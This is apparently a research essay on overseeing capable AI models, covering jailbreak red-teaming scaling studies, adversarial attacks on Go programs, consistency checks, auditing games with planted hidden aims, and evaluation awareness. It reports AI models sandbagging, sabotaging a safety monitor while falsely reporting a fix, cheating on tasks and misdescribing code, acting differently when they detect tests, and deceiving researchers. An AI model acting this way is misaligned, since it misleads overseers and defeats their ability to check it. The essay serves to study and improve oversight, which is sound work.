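People have handed over writing questions more completely than any other step. They could do so because they had already narrowed the search to injuries in a story, false details in a news question or the wording of a textbook problem. In most of these designs, people now choose a weakness and prepare seeds, articles or reference programs at the beginning, then do spot checks at the end. This can still be a lot of work. Sayeedi and colleagues had two people independently check every reference answer, and rewrote any solution that mishandled an unusual case.

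This division also makes it hard to say whether AI systems are better probers than people overall. A fair test would give people, an automated prober and mixed teams the same new model and the same budget, assign participants to groups at random, and let them all decide what to look for. Human judges who didn't know where each reported failure came from would then count the distinct weaknesses each group found. Bartolo and colleagues assigned people at random but had them write one kind of question, and Crucible's users could choose their methods but not their targets' secrets. None of these studies measures how well AI systems choose what to look for without being told, which is the step where overseers most need help.

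## Experiments with questioners weaker than the model

If models keep improving, human overseers will eventually have to question models that are better than humans at nearly everything. Researchers can study this situation now by having weak AI models question strong ones, or by looking for faults in systems that already surpass people, such as Go and chess programs.

### Weak models against strong ones

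*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether probing fails when the target becomes more capable than the questioner. AI models tried to get other models to comply with harmful requests, in more than 600 questioner-target pairs. Safety-trained models usually refuse this work, so the researchers first retrained the 22 questioners not to refuse. The 29 targets ranged from a very small Llama model to OpenAI's o3.

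Each questioner made about 25 attempts at each of 50 requests, using published methods that imitate human red-teamers. The researchers counted a request as a success if any attempt worked, and kept the best method's result for each pair. They measured ability by score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam on which guessing earns about 0.11.

Questioners' average success rose almost linearly with their scores. Targets became harder to break as their own scores rose, gradually at first and then rapidly once they passed 0.62, the best questioner's score. The result about questioners is more reliable, because a target has the same faults whoever questions it, so any difference in how many are exposed must come from the questioners. When one target is harder to break than another, it may have fewer faults, or the questioners may have missed more of them.

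To describe both results with one curve, Panfilov and colleagues used the logit transformation, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). It stretches differences near 0 and 1, so going from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 adds 2.50. They define the capability gap as

gap = logit(questioner's score) − logit(target's score)

The gap is zero when the two are equally able and negative when the questioner is behind. For each target they then fitted

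logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

This gives an S-shaped curve like the ones used in item response theory. The value of k sets how steeply success rises with the gap, and b sets how often an equally able questioner succeeds.

Take Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B as the target. It scored 0.63, and its fitted values are k = 2.05 and b = 2.83. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.46 as a questioner. Its gap is logit(0.46) − logit(0.63) = −0.16 − 0.53 = −0.69. The logit of its success rate is then 2.05 × (−0.69) + 2.83, or about 1.4, which converts back to 80%. The same calculation for other questioners gives:

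| Questioner | Score | Gap | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, without refusals | 0.62 | −0.04 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | −0.69 | 80% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.21 | −1.86 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.15 | −2.27 | 14% |

Success against this target drops to half only when the questioner's score falls to about 0.30, less than half of the target's own.

A low success rate may mean only that the questioner needs more attempts. If attempts are independent and all requests are equally hard, 80% success over 25 attempts means a success rate of about 6% per attempt, and 27% means about 1.3%. At the lower rate, Vicuna-7B could reach 80% with about 130 attempts. But *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that false alarms accumulate too. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, the chance of at least one false success is 22% over 25 failed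 attempts and 73% over 130, so making more attempts helps only if someone checks the successes.

### The forecast for people

Panfilov and colleagues used the median curve to forecast how well people will do against future models. They represented a human red-teamer by a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. The published values for the median curve are 1.73 and −0.79. The second agrees with the curves for individual targets if it is the gap at which success falls to half, so that logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (gap + 0.79). (If it were b in the earlier formula, an equally able questioner would succeed only 31% of the time, far less than on most of the individual curves.) The forecast for a person is then:

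| Target's score | Person's success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 89% |
| 0.90 | 79% |
| 0.95 | 51% |
| 0.98 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 6% |

Nearly all of the decline in the forecast comes in the last few points of the exam, where scores are the least reliable measure of ability. If 3% of the exam's answer keys were wrong, a flawless model would score about 0.97, and the forecast would never fall below 29%. The curves for o3 and three other reasoning models are also flatter than the median, with k close to 1. On o3's curve, the person would succeed 15% of the time against a target that scored 0.99.

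The red-teamers' score of 0.898 is assumed rather than measured. It is probably too high for any individual, since the exam covers law, chemistry, engineering, philosophy and ten other categories. If a typical red-teamer would score 0.60, the formula gives a success rate of only 16% against a model that scores 0.898. That seems low given that AISI's experts have broken every system they tested, though they could make far more than 25 attempts.

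Models are imperfect stand-ins for people in other ways. The questioners started afresh on each request, whereas a person who finds a trick will try it on the next one, as some participants did in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. Weak models sometimes failed to write their message in the required format, a problem people wouldn't have, and Panfilov and colleagues counted those attempts as failures. Each curve also includes a point for making the harmful request once, in plain words, which the researchers treated as a questioner that scored at the level of random guessing. A single attempt succeeds less often than the best of 25, so this point probably makes the curves too steep.

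The exam is also a rough measure of probing skill. Success correlated most strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy, and less strongly with scores in science and engineering. Training can also make a model better at probing. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports consistent gains in a small model, and Wallace and colleagues describe how OpenAI did the same on a larger scale with GPT-Red. Panfilov and colleagues accept that their framework may not capture such gains from training, but note that probers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

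The individual curves can't show that success depends on the gap, because each target's score is constant and changing it would only change b. If the gap alone determined success, all targets would reach 50% at about the same gap. The Qwen2.5 models roughly do, at gaps between −0.6 and −1.4, and their combined curve predicted results for newer closed models fairly well. But across all targets except four early Llama models, the gap at 50% success ranges from +1.2 to −1.4, so against some targets a questioner has to be well ahead to succeed half the time.

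Those four Llama models don't fit the general trend at all. Llama-2-7B scored 0.21, about a third of the best questioner's score, yet its fitted curve puts that questioner's success rate at only 12%. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing even harmless requests, and Llama-3-8B seems to have been trained against attacks of this kind. Later Llama models fit the trend again. Safety training can therefore outweigh a very large difference in ability, so forecasts based on ability alone are unreliable.

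The study also counts only compliance with harmful requests as a fault. A more capable model may recognise such requests better, and so have fewer of these faults to find. The results don't show whether weaker questioners would also miss factual errors, careless work or hidden aims.

### Newer tests

Recent results support the claim that weak questioners have low success rates against strong models, but not the claim that each stronger model is harder to break. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used free models of about 30 billion parameters to question three Anthropic models. Franco tried the same 7,826 requests on all three with two methods, and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed.

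| Target | Method that revises after each reply | Method without feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

The questioners were presumably far weaker than their targets, yet they got between 426 and 1,282 harmful replies from each target. These replies are useful to an overseer who wants to know what faults exist.

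Fable 5.1 was the newest target and the easiest to break. But Franco questioned it with a newer model than the one used on the other two targets, so a smaller capability gap may be part of the reason. A generally better questioner doesn't obviously explain why the increase from Fable 5 was much larger for the method without feedback.

Measured success rates also depend on the judge. Of the replies that the five judges examined, GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0% harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that even with a single judge, success rates for different targets aren't comparable if the judge makes more mistakes on one target's replies than on another's. Franco's ranking has this problem too, even though it used the same panel throughout.

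Greater ability can make a model more vulnerable to probes that contain a disguised instruction it has to work out. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes an ability threshold that researchers have repeatedly found for such probes. A model below it misunderstands the instruction and replies harmlessly, while a model above it understands and complies, unless its safety training covers that disguise. These probes can therefore succeed more often as models improve, at least for a while.

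A model can be trained to probe a stronger one, but it needs suitable targets to practise on. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a method that trained the prober on an undefended model alongside the frontier target had no success against two versions of GPT-5.6, even with ten attempts. Training on targets of intermediate difficulty worked better. Overseers who want automated probers to keep up with stronger models may therefore need access to a series of models, each a little harder to break than the last.

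### How a bad player beat a superhuman Go program

A questioner far less capable than its target can still find a serious weakness if it can search by trial and error. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo. It could also query KataGo's neural network on any position to find which moves the network favoured, but it had no access to the network's internal values.

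The first adversary got a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead to end games early, while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this method and trained another adversary, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

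Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It is far behind KataGo on any general measure of Go skill, so a forecast based on that gap would have predicted almost no success. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the pattern from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other people have used the pattern to beat several other leading Go programs.

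Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although Go players had been using KataGo since 2019. People could exploit it easily once a machine had found it. KataGo's developer suggested a reason in a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo learned mostly by playing itself, and a simple way of judging whether stones are safe would have worked in more than 99.9% of the positions that came up. Human players seldom create such rings either, so ordinary play was unlikely to expose the mistake.

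### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, with no wins in 50 games against one repaired version. After more training, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against later repairs:

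| Repair | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| About seven more months of training on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program, attacked with a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| Training on both of those attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the repairs worked completely, but some made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions, though a different adversary still won 42% when it examined 65,536. Across those rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as repairing the weaknesses. An overseer who can still find weaknesses could therefore fall behind because finding them takes too much computing.

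Most of the later attacks were variations on the first. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, KataGo's developer wrote that the attacks on the nine-round program and on the new type of network were still ring attacks. An overseer who knows about an old weakness therefore has a good place to start looking for new ones, even after the old one has been repaired.

People have had more trouble exploiting the repaired versions of KataGo. A Go expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand. But according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, one of the attacks is difficult for people to learn and requires more precision the further KataGo searches. In the website's example game, a person beat a version that examined only one position per move.

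Go is unusually well suited to this kind of search because a program can play millions of games and use the rules to determine who won. There are no comparable rules for judging whether legal advice is good.

### Contradictions as evidence

Overseers can sometimes prove that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) do this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* by asking related questions whose true answers must satisfy a known rule. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one is wrong.

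Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of raising taxes if it wins. The chance that it wins and then raises taxes must be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If the model gives 40% when asked directly, the overseer knows before the election that at least one of the three forecasts is wrong, but doesn't know which, or what the right forecasts would be.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure the size of a contradiction by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the measure is

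V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

V is zero when p and q add up to 1. If p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, V is about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for a failed check. If p = 0.89 and q = 0.01, the sum is also off by 0.1, but V is about 0.057, because the same discrepancy is more serious when a forecast is close to certainty.

Fluri and colleagues applied their checks to chess, forecasting and law. In chess they tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that rates positions from −1 (a sure loss) to 1 (a sure win). The table gives the share of cases with a large contradiction, defined as a difference above 0.5 in chess and a score above 0.2 on the 0-to-1 forecasting measures.

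| System | What should hold | Large contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Leela | Turning or reflecting a board without pawns doesn't change the rating | 0.09% |
| Leela | Playing the only legal move doesn't change the rating | 0.01% |
| GPT-4 | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | Running totals never fall and record times never rise | 16.0% |
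| GPT-4 | The chances of two events, and of each given the other, obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | A worse criminal record never turns a refusal of bail into approval | 5% |

Leela's contradictions were rare but sometimes extreme. In one position from a real game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but its estimate fell to zero once Black played the move Leela recommended. A novice who knew nothing about the position could see that at least one of the estimates was wrong. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

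When contradictions are rare, the way overseers choose cases affects how many they find. A program that kept altering chess positions to make Leela's contradictions worse found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did. Fluri and colleagues also tested a small model trained to predict whether a court would find a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact of the case seldom changed the model's verdict. Rewording the fact to which it gave most weight flipped half of its "no violation" verdicts, but the researchers had to look inside the model to find that fact.

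Overseers can also learn something about a forecaster's accuracy from its consistency. Paleka and colleagues tested various forecasters on questions with known outcomes. Violations of the rule in the election example had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from prediction websites, and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For errors on the MMLU exam, the figures were 0.55 and 0.38. Other checks were much less informative. The check on opposites, for example, had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second.

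### The limits of consistency

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. One that answers 50% to every question passes the checks on opposites and rewording, but its forecasts are useless. Some apparent contradictions are false alarms because the reworded question has a slightly different meaning, so Fluri and colleagues checked the rewordings by hand.

Developers could also spoil a check by training models to pass it. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to related questions to remove contradictions between them. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but its accuracy and its consistency on other checks did not reliably improve. Fluri and colleagues saw a similar problem when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering. Large contradictions between answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but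 those between answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Overseers would therefore need to keep some checks out of training and invent new ones.

The forecasting models in these studies are old, and newer ones may contradict themselves less. But Fluri and colleagues' results suggest that complex checks will stay useful longer than simple ones. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, large contradictions between forecasts for opposite outcomes fell by about four fifths, but violations of Bayes' rule fell only from 68.6% to 58.8%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, still failed more than half of Paleka and colleagues' checks on opposite outcomes, though those checks used a stricter threshold.

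### What a weaker questioner can still do

An overseer who is less capable than a model can still write down rules that its answers must obey, without machine help. At GPT-4's rate of contradiction on Bayes' rule, a person would need about two sets of questions to find a large contradiction. At Leela's rates, it would take about 1,100 positions on rotated boards and about 10,000 on forced moves. So as systems become more reliable, machines have to generate and search the cases. The method also depends on exact rules like those of probability and chess, and few such rules connect the parts of a business plan.

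Finding a weakness like KataGo's requires machine search and a clear result, but not rules that connect different answers. Once a machine has found a pattern, people can repeat it, recognise it in new forms and try it on other systems.

Questioners can use plain conversation without machine search or formal structure. Panfilov's results suggest that conversation will work less often as models become more capable relative to their questioners, though the decline will probably be more gradual than the forecast implies. Weaker questioners can partly compensate by trying more often, as long as someone can tell real successes from false ones.

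Overseers can also use information that the model lacks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) applies this idea to the programs that mark AI agents' work. One AI system looks for ways to cheat the marking program, and another repairs the program. The first system can read the program's source code, and the researchers argue that the resulting repairs should therefore withstand a stronger system that can't. A developer's staff similarly have access to the model's logs, earlier versions and internal workings, which outside questioners usually can't see.

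All these methods need a sign of failure that a weaker questioner can recognise, such as a harmful reply, a lost game or a contradiction. A model with a hidden aim might show none of these signs, no matter how many questions the overseer asks.

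## Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers can test whether auditors would detect a hidden aim by planting one in a model. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and a second team has to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first team knows the flaw, researchers can count what the auditors miss. The first team can also train the model not to confess. Auditing games are therefore the closest available test of whether questioning can expose an aim that a model conceals.

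### Games with human auditors

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the developers intended, and to keep this aim secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that audited the model found the aim. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 99%. Conversation with the model may also have contributed little to the teams' success. When Anthropic later set AI agents the same challenge, the most important tools were those for searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals, which outside questioners usually lack.

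Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a harder game at the UK's AISI in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during tests. One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them did worse than they could on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the organisers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag, but the team could add harmless oddities to any of the five models, such as overusing double negatives, so odd behaviour alone did not prove that a model was sandbagging.

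The auditors, another three or four people, knew what kind of fault to look for. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, prompt the models and check their internals for signs of deception. They classified one model out of five correctly, catching one sandbagger, missing the other and wrongly flagging all three sound models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Calling all five models sound would have classified three correctly.

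The false accusations matter as much as the miss because they show that the auditors' prompts drew suspicious replies from sound models as well as flawed ones, so the replies couldn't be used to tell the two apart. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved sound models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An overseer who only wants to know what a model can do could still use the method.

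Auditors do much better when the model doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two sound ones. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that it had fixed the problem.

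An AI auditor generated about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to study the results, and classified all five models correctly. Random guessing would achieve this about 3% of the time. The AI auditor's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Its summaries of single conversations had nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the average scores didn't reveal it because the other two models also misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

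Two hours were enough in this game, but even 240 hours were too few in AISI's. The games differ in several ways, but concealment is probably the main reason for the different results. People are also poor at detecting deception by questioning, as the festival detectives were.

### How AI auditors choose their questions

People cannot easily repeat an auditing game, because they know the answer after playing it once, and there are too few expert auditors for large experiments. Anthropic gave these limits as one reason for building AI auditing agents in 2025. Another was that people without such help might fall behind as AI development speeds up.

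Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is probably the most widely used of these tools. A person writes a seed instruction describing a situation to set up and a behaviour to look for. An AI auditor then plays every part except the target's. According to Anthropic, the auditor can write the target's standing instructions, send it messages, invent tools for it and make up what those tools return. After each reply, the auditor decides what to try next. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach, an extra ability that some theorists have proposed giving to a weak verifier. A judge model then scores the conversation for signs of misbehaviour.

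Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions, eliciting deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. The company has since used it on every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Anthropic has also connected it to Bloom, a tool that tests one chosen behaviour in depth, whereas Petri tests many.

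### How many planted flaws they find

One of Anthropic's agents, built before Petri, could chat with a model, search its training data and inspect its internals. Working alone, it found the secret aim from the 2025 game 13% of the time, and it tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many copies at once and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

That gain is smaller than it looks, because if each copy had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four copies would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. So either the copies tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling step often failed to pick out the right answer. Anthropic also used this model while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new one. A different agent, which looked for any worrying behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but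 a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested an agent on far more targets. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one without being told what to look for and listed ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

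| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the results of a Petri audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus one of three unusual ways of prompting the model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with a second AI system writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |

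The unusual ways of prompting didn't help by themselves: making the model continue plain text, write the user's next message, or finish a reply that the agent had begun. They became the best tools once a second AI system varied the prompts. Without that help, the agent didn't use them well, and it never tried plain-text prompting in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

These rates measure how well an AI system decides what to look for without being told, which most studies of automated probers leave out. An agent that can only chat identifies the planted flaw about a third of the time when allowed ten guesses. In real use, somebody would have to check all ten guesses.

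Averages also hide large differences between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. If runs are independent, four of them would have a 71% chance of finding that habit at least once, but they would also produce up to 40 guesses to check.

None of these results compares people and agents on equal terms. Three of four human teams beat the pooled agents' 42% on the same model, but four teams is a small sample and the agents date from mid-2025. In Treutlein's game, a person working with an agent did better than the agent alone, but nobody tested a person working alone.

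### What people still supply

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how people write Petri's seed instructions. They spend most of their time brainstorming a long list of things a model might do, drawing on real incidents, other people's research and talks with colleagues. They turn the promising ideas into rough instructions, try them on a few models, read the conversations and revise. They sometimes include an older model that misbehaves readily, to check that an instruction can bring out the behaviour. This is a sensible precaution, because a test that no model has ever failed may not measure anything.

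Such a list can also mislead. In *AuditBench*, giving the agent Petri's results made it perform slightly worse overall. Petri's standard seed instructions mostly concerned dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and few of the 14 behaviours were of that kind. Agents that read the results asked the target about a third as many questions as other agents did, and half of them used those questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

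Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than checking it. One of their models praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditing agent using ordinary chat rarely found this, because the agent had no reason to say where it worked. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model repeatedly wrote as users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent then asked how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs.

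Agents also misread evidence. One model grew more excitable as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. A human reader might have done better, though nobody tested that.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws are probably easier to find. Researchers plant them with brief, narrow training, which changes a small and fairly recognisable part of the model, whereas a flaw that developed over a whole training run may be more spread out. Some tools may work only because of how the researchers planted the flaw. For instance, when a second AI system wrote the prompts, having the model continue plain text led the agent to the planted behaviour in over 80% of runs on models trained on written documents, but it helped far less on models trained on example conversations. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that some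 of the confessions in their audit had a similar cause.

Planted flaws may also be harder to find than ones that arise in training. The team that made AISI's sandbagging models was trying to defeat the auditors, so the case resembles a dishonest developer more than an accident of training. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models had no need to reason about when to underperform, so auditors couldn't catch them by reading their reasoning. A model that developed the same behaviour on its own might reason about it in writing, but it might also adapt to the audit, which would make it harder to catch.

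In *AuditBench*, average success across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of training and 22.2% on the hardest, for the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type is most like a natural flaw, and I don't think argument can settle it. An overseer therefore can't take a success rate from these auditing games as the share of a real model's faults that an audit would find.

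The games have another bias that better training methods wouldn't remove. People can only plant flaws they have thought of, and auditors with similar worries will find these more easily than flaws nobody has imagined. But audits do find natural flaws too. Anthropic's agents found several unplanned behaviours in Claude 4, including a drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss".

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

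A probe is less useful if the model recognises it and changes its answer as a result. In the earlier example of a good question, a flawed model fails 90% of the time and a sound one 10%, which gives an expected information gain of 0.531 bits. If the flawed model recognises the test half the time and then behaves like the sound one, it fails only 50% of the time, and the gain drops to 0.147 bits. An overseer can make up for this by asking more questions, as long as recognition is a matter of chance each time. If the model always recognises the question, the gain is zero however often the overseer asks it.

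Current models recognise tests fairly well when asked to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's range, the newest model did best. Training can also increase how often models bring up being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, reports an increase from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one training run.

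Counting a model's remarks about being tested is an unreliable measure of test awareness, though. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Unprompted remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two models, so an overseer who counted only remarks would have thought test awareness was declining.

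Anthropic now also looks inside the model. In 43% of its audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, it found internal signs that recognising a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures come from the company's system card. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the card for giving little idea of how the model's choices changed. The criticism is fair, because nobody can correct for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

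Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In a quick and tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had also looked almost perfectly honest on the wider benchmark, and peralice at first took the few reported cheats for grading errors, but the model's descriptions of its solutions turned out not to match its code.

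But recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how AI agents respond to warnings and restrictions in the middle of long tasks. All six models they examined at OpenAI did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and telling it the wrong purpose made them worse.

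A model's behavior may therefore depend on what it guesses the tester wants. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer, then decided that the test probably called for pouring, and poured. One of the tested models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and the episodes where it suspected a test may have differed in other ways.

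### Making probes look real

Developers try to remove the signs that reveal a test to the model. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its seed instructions with more concrete detail and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the AI auditor for rewriting. Together these changes cut test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. However, Anthropic measured recognition by the models' own remarks, and says it has no firm evidence about recognition that models don't mention.

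In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used a stricter measure. They showed an AI judge one audit conversation and one real one and asked which was the test. An audit indistinguishable from a real conversation would pass as real half the time. Petri's coding audits passed 4.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the AI auditor real software projects, real tools and the instructions that real products use, the figure rose to 32.8%, which means the judge still picked out the audit about two times in three.

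Real materials help much less when the situation itself is suspicious. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, audits almost never passed as real. Rewriting the scenario raised the share that passed to 15.0%, and adding real materials raised it only to 19.3%. This looks like a lasting difficulty for overseers, because learning how a model behaves with secret information or unusual power requires putting it in that position, which few real users do.

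Realism can also make an audit less informative. After Anthropic made the temptations in its scenarios less obvious, some models overlooked them, so their good behaviour was no evidence of what they would do if they noticed. More realistic audits also don't always change the result. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated, though that model is older than the one whose cheating fell sharply in peralice's experiment.

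Kissane and colleagues' judge was also more likely to misclassify real conversations as tests when they contained harmful requests. If deployed models make the same mistake, their behaviour in tests may match their behaviour in some of the real situations that matter most.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, after pre-release testing, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a large improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Gangwar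 (2026) relays in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

Nobody is known to have planted these faults, so the case partly addresses the worry about auditing games. It shows that tests can expose serious misbehaviour that arose on its own in one of the most capable models yet built, and that a company will sometimes give up a launch because of it. Feffer and colleagues found no such result in the six red-team campaigns they reviewed in 2024.

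It is unclear whether people or AI systems wrote the tests that exposed these behaviours in GPT-6.1 Astra, or who first thought to look for them. The case is good evidence that overseers, with whatever help they had, could still find important faults, but it reveals little about how much of the questioning was human. Auditors had also known for years to look for models that deceive researchers or exceed their instructions. A model with a fault nobody had thought to look for might have passed.
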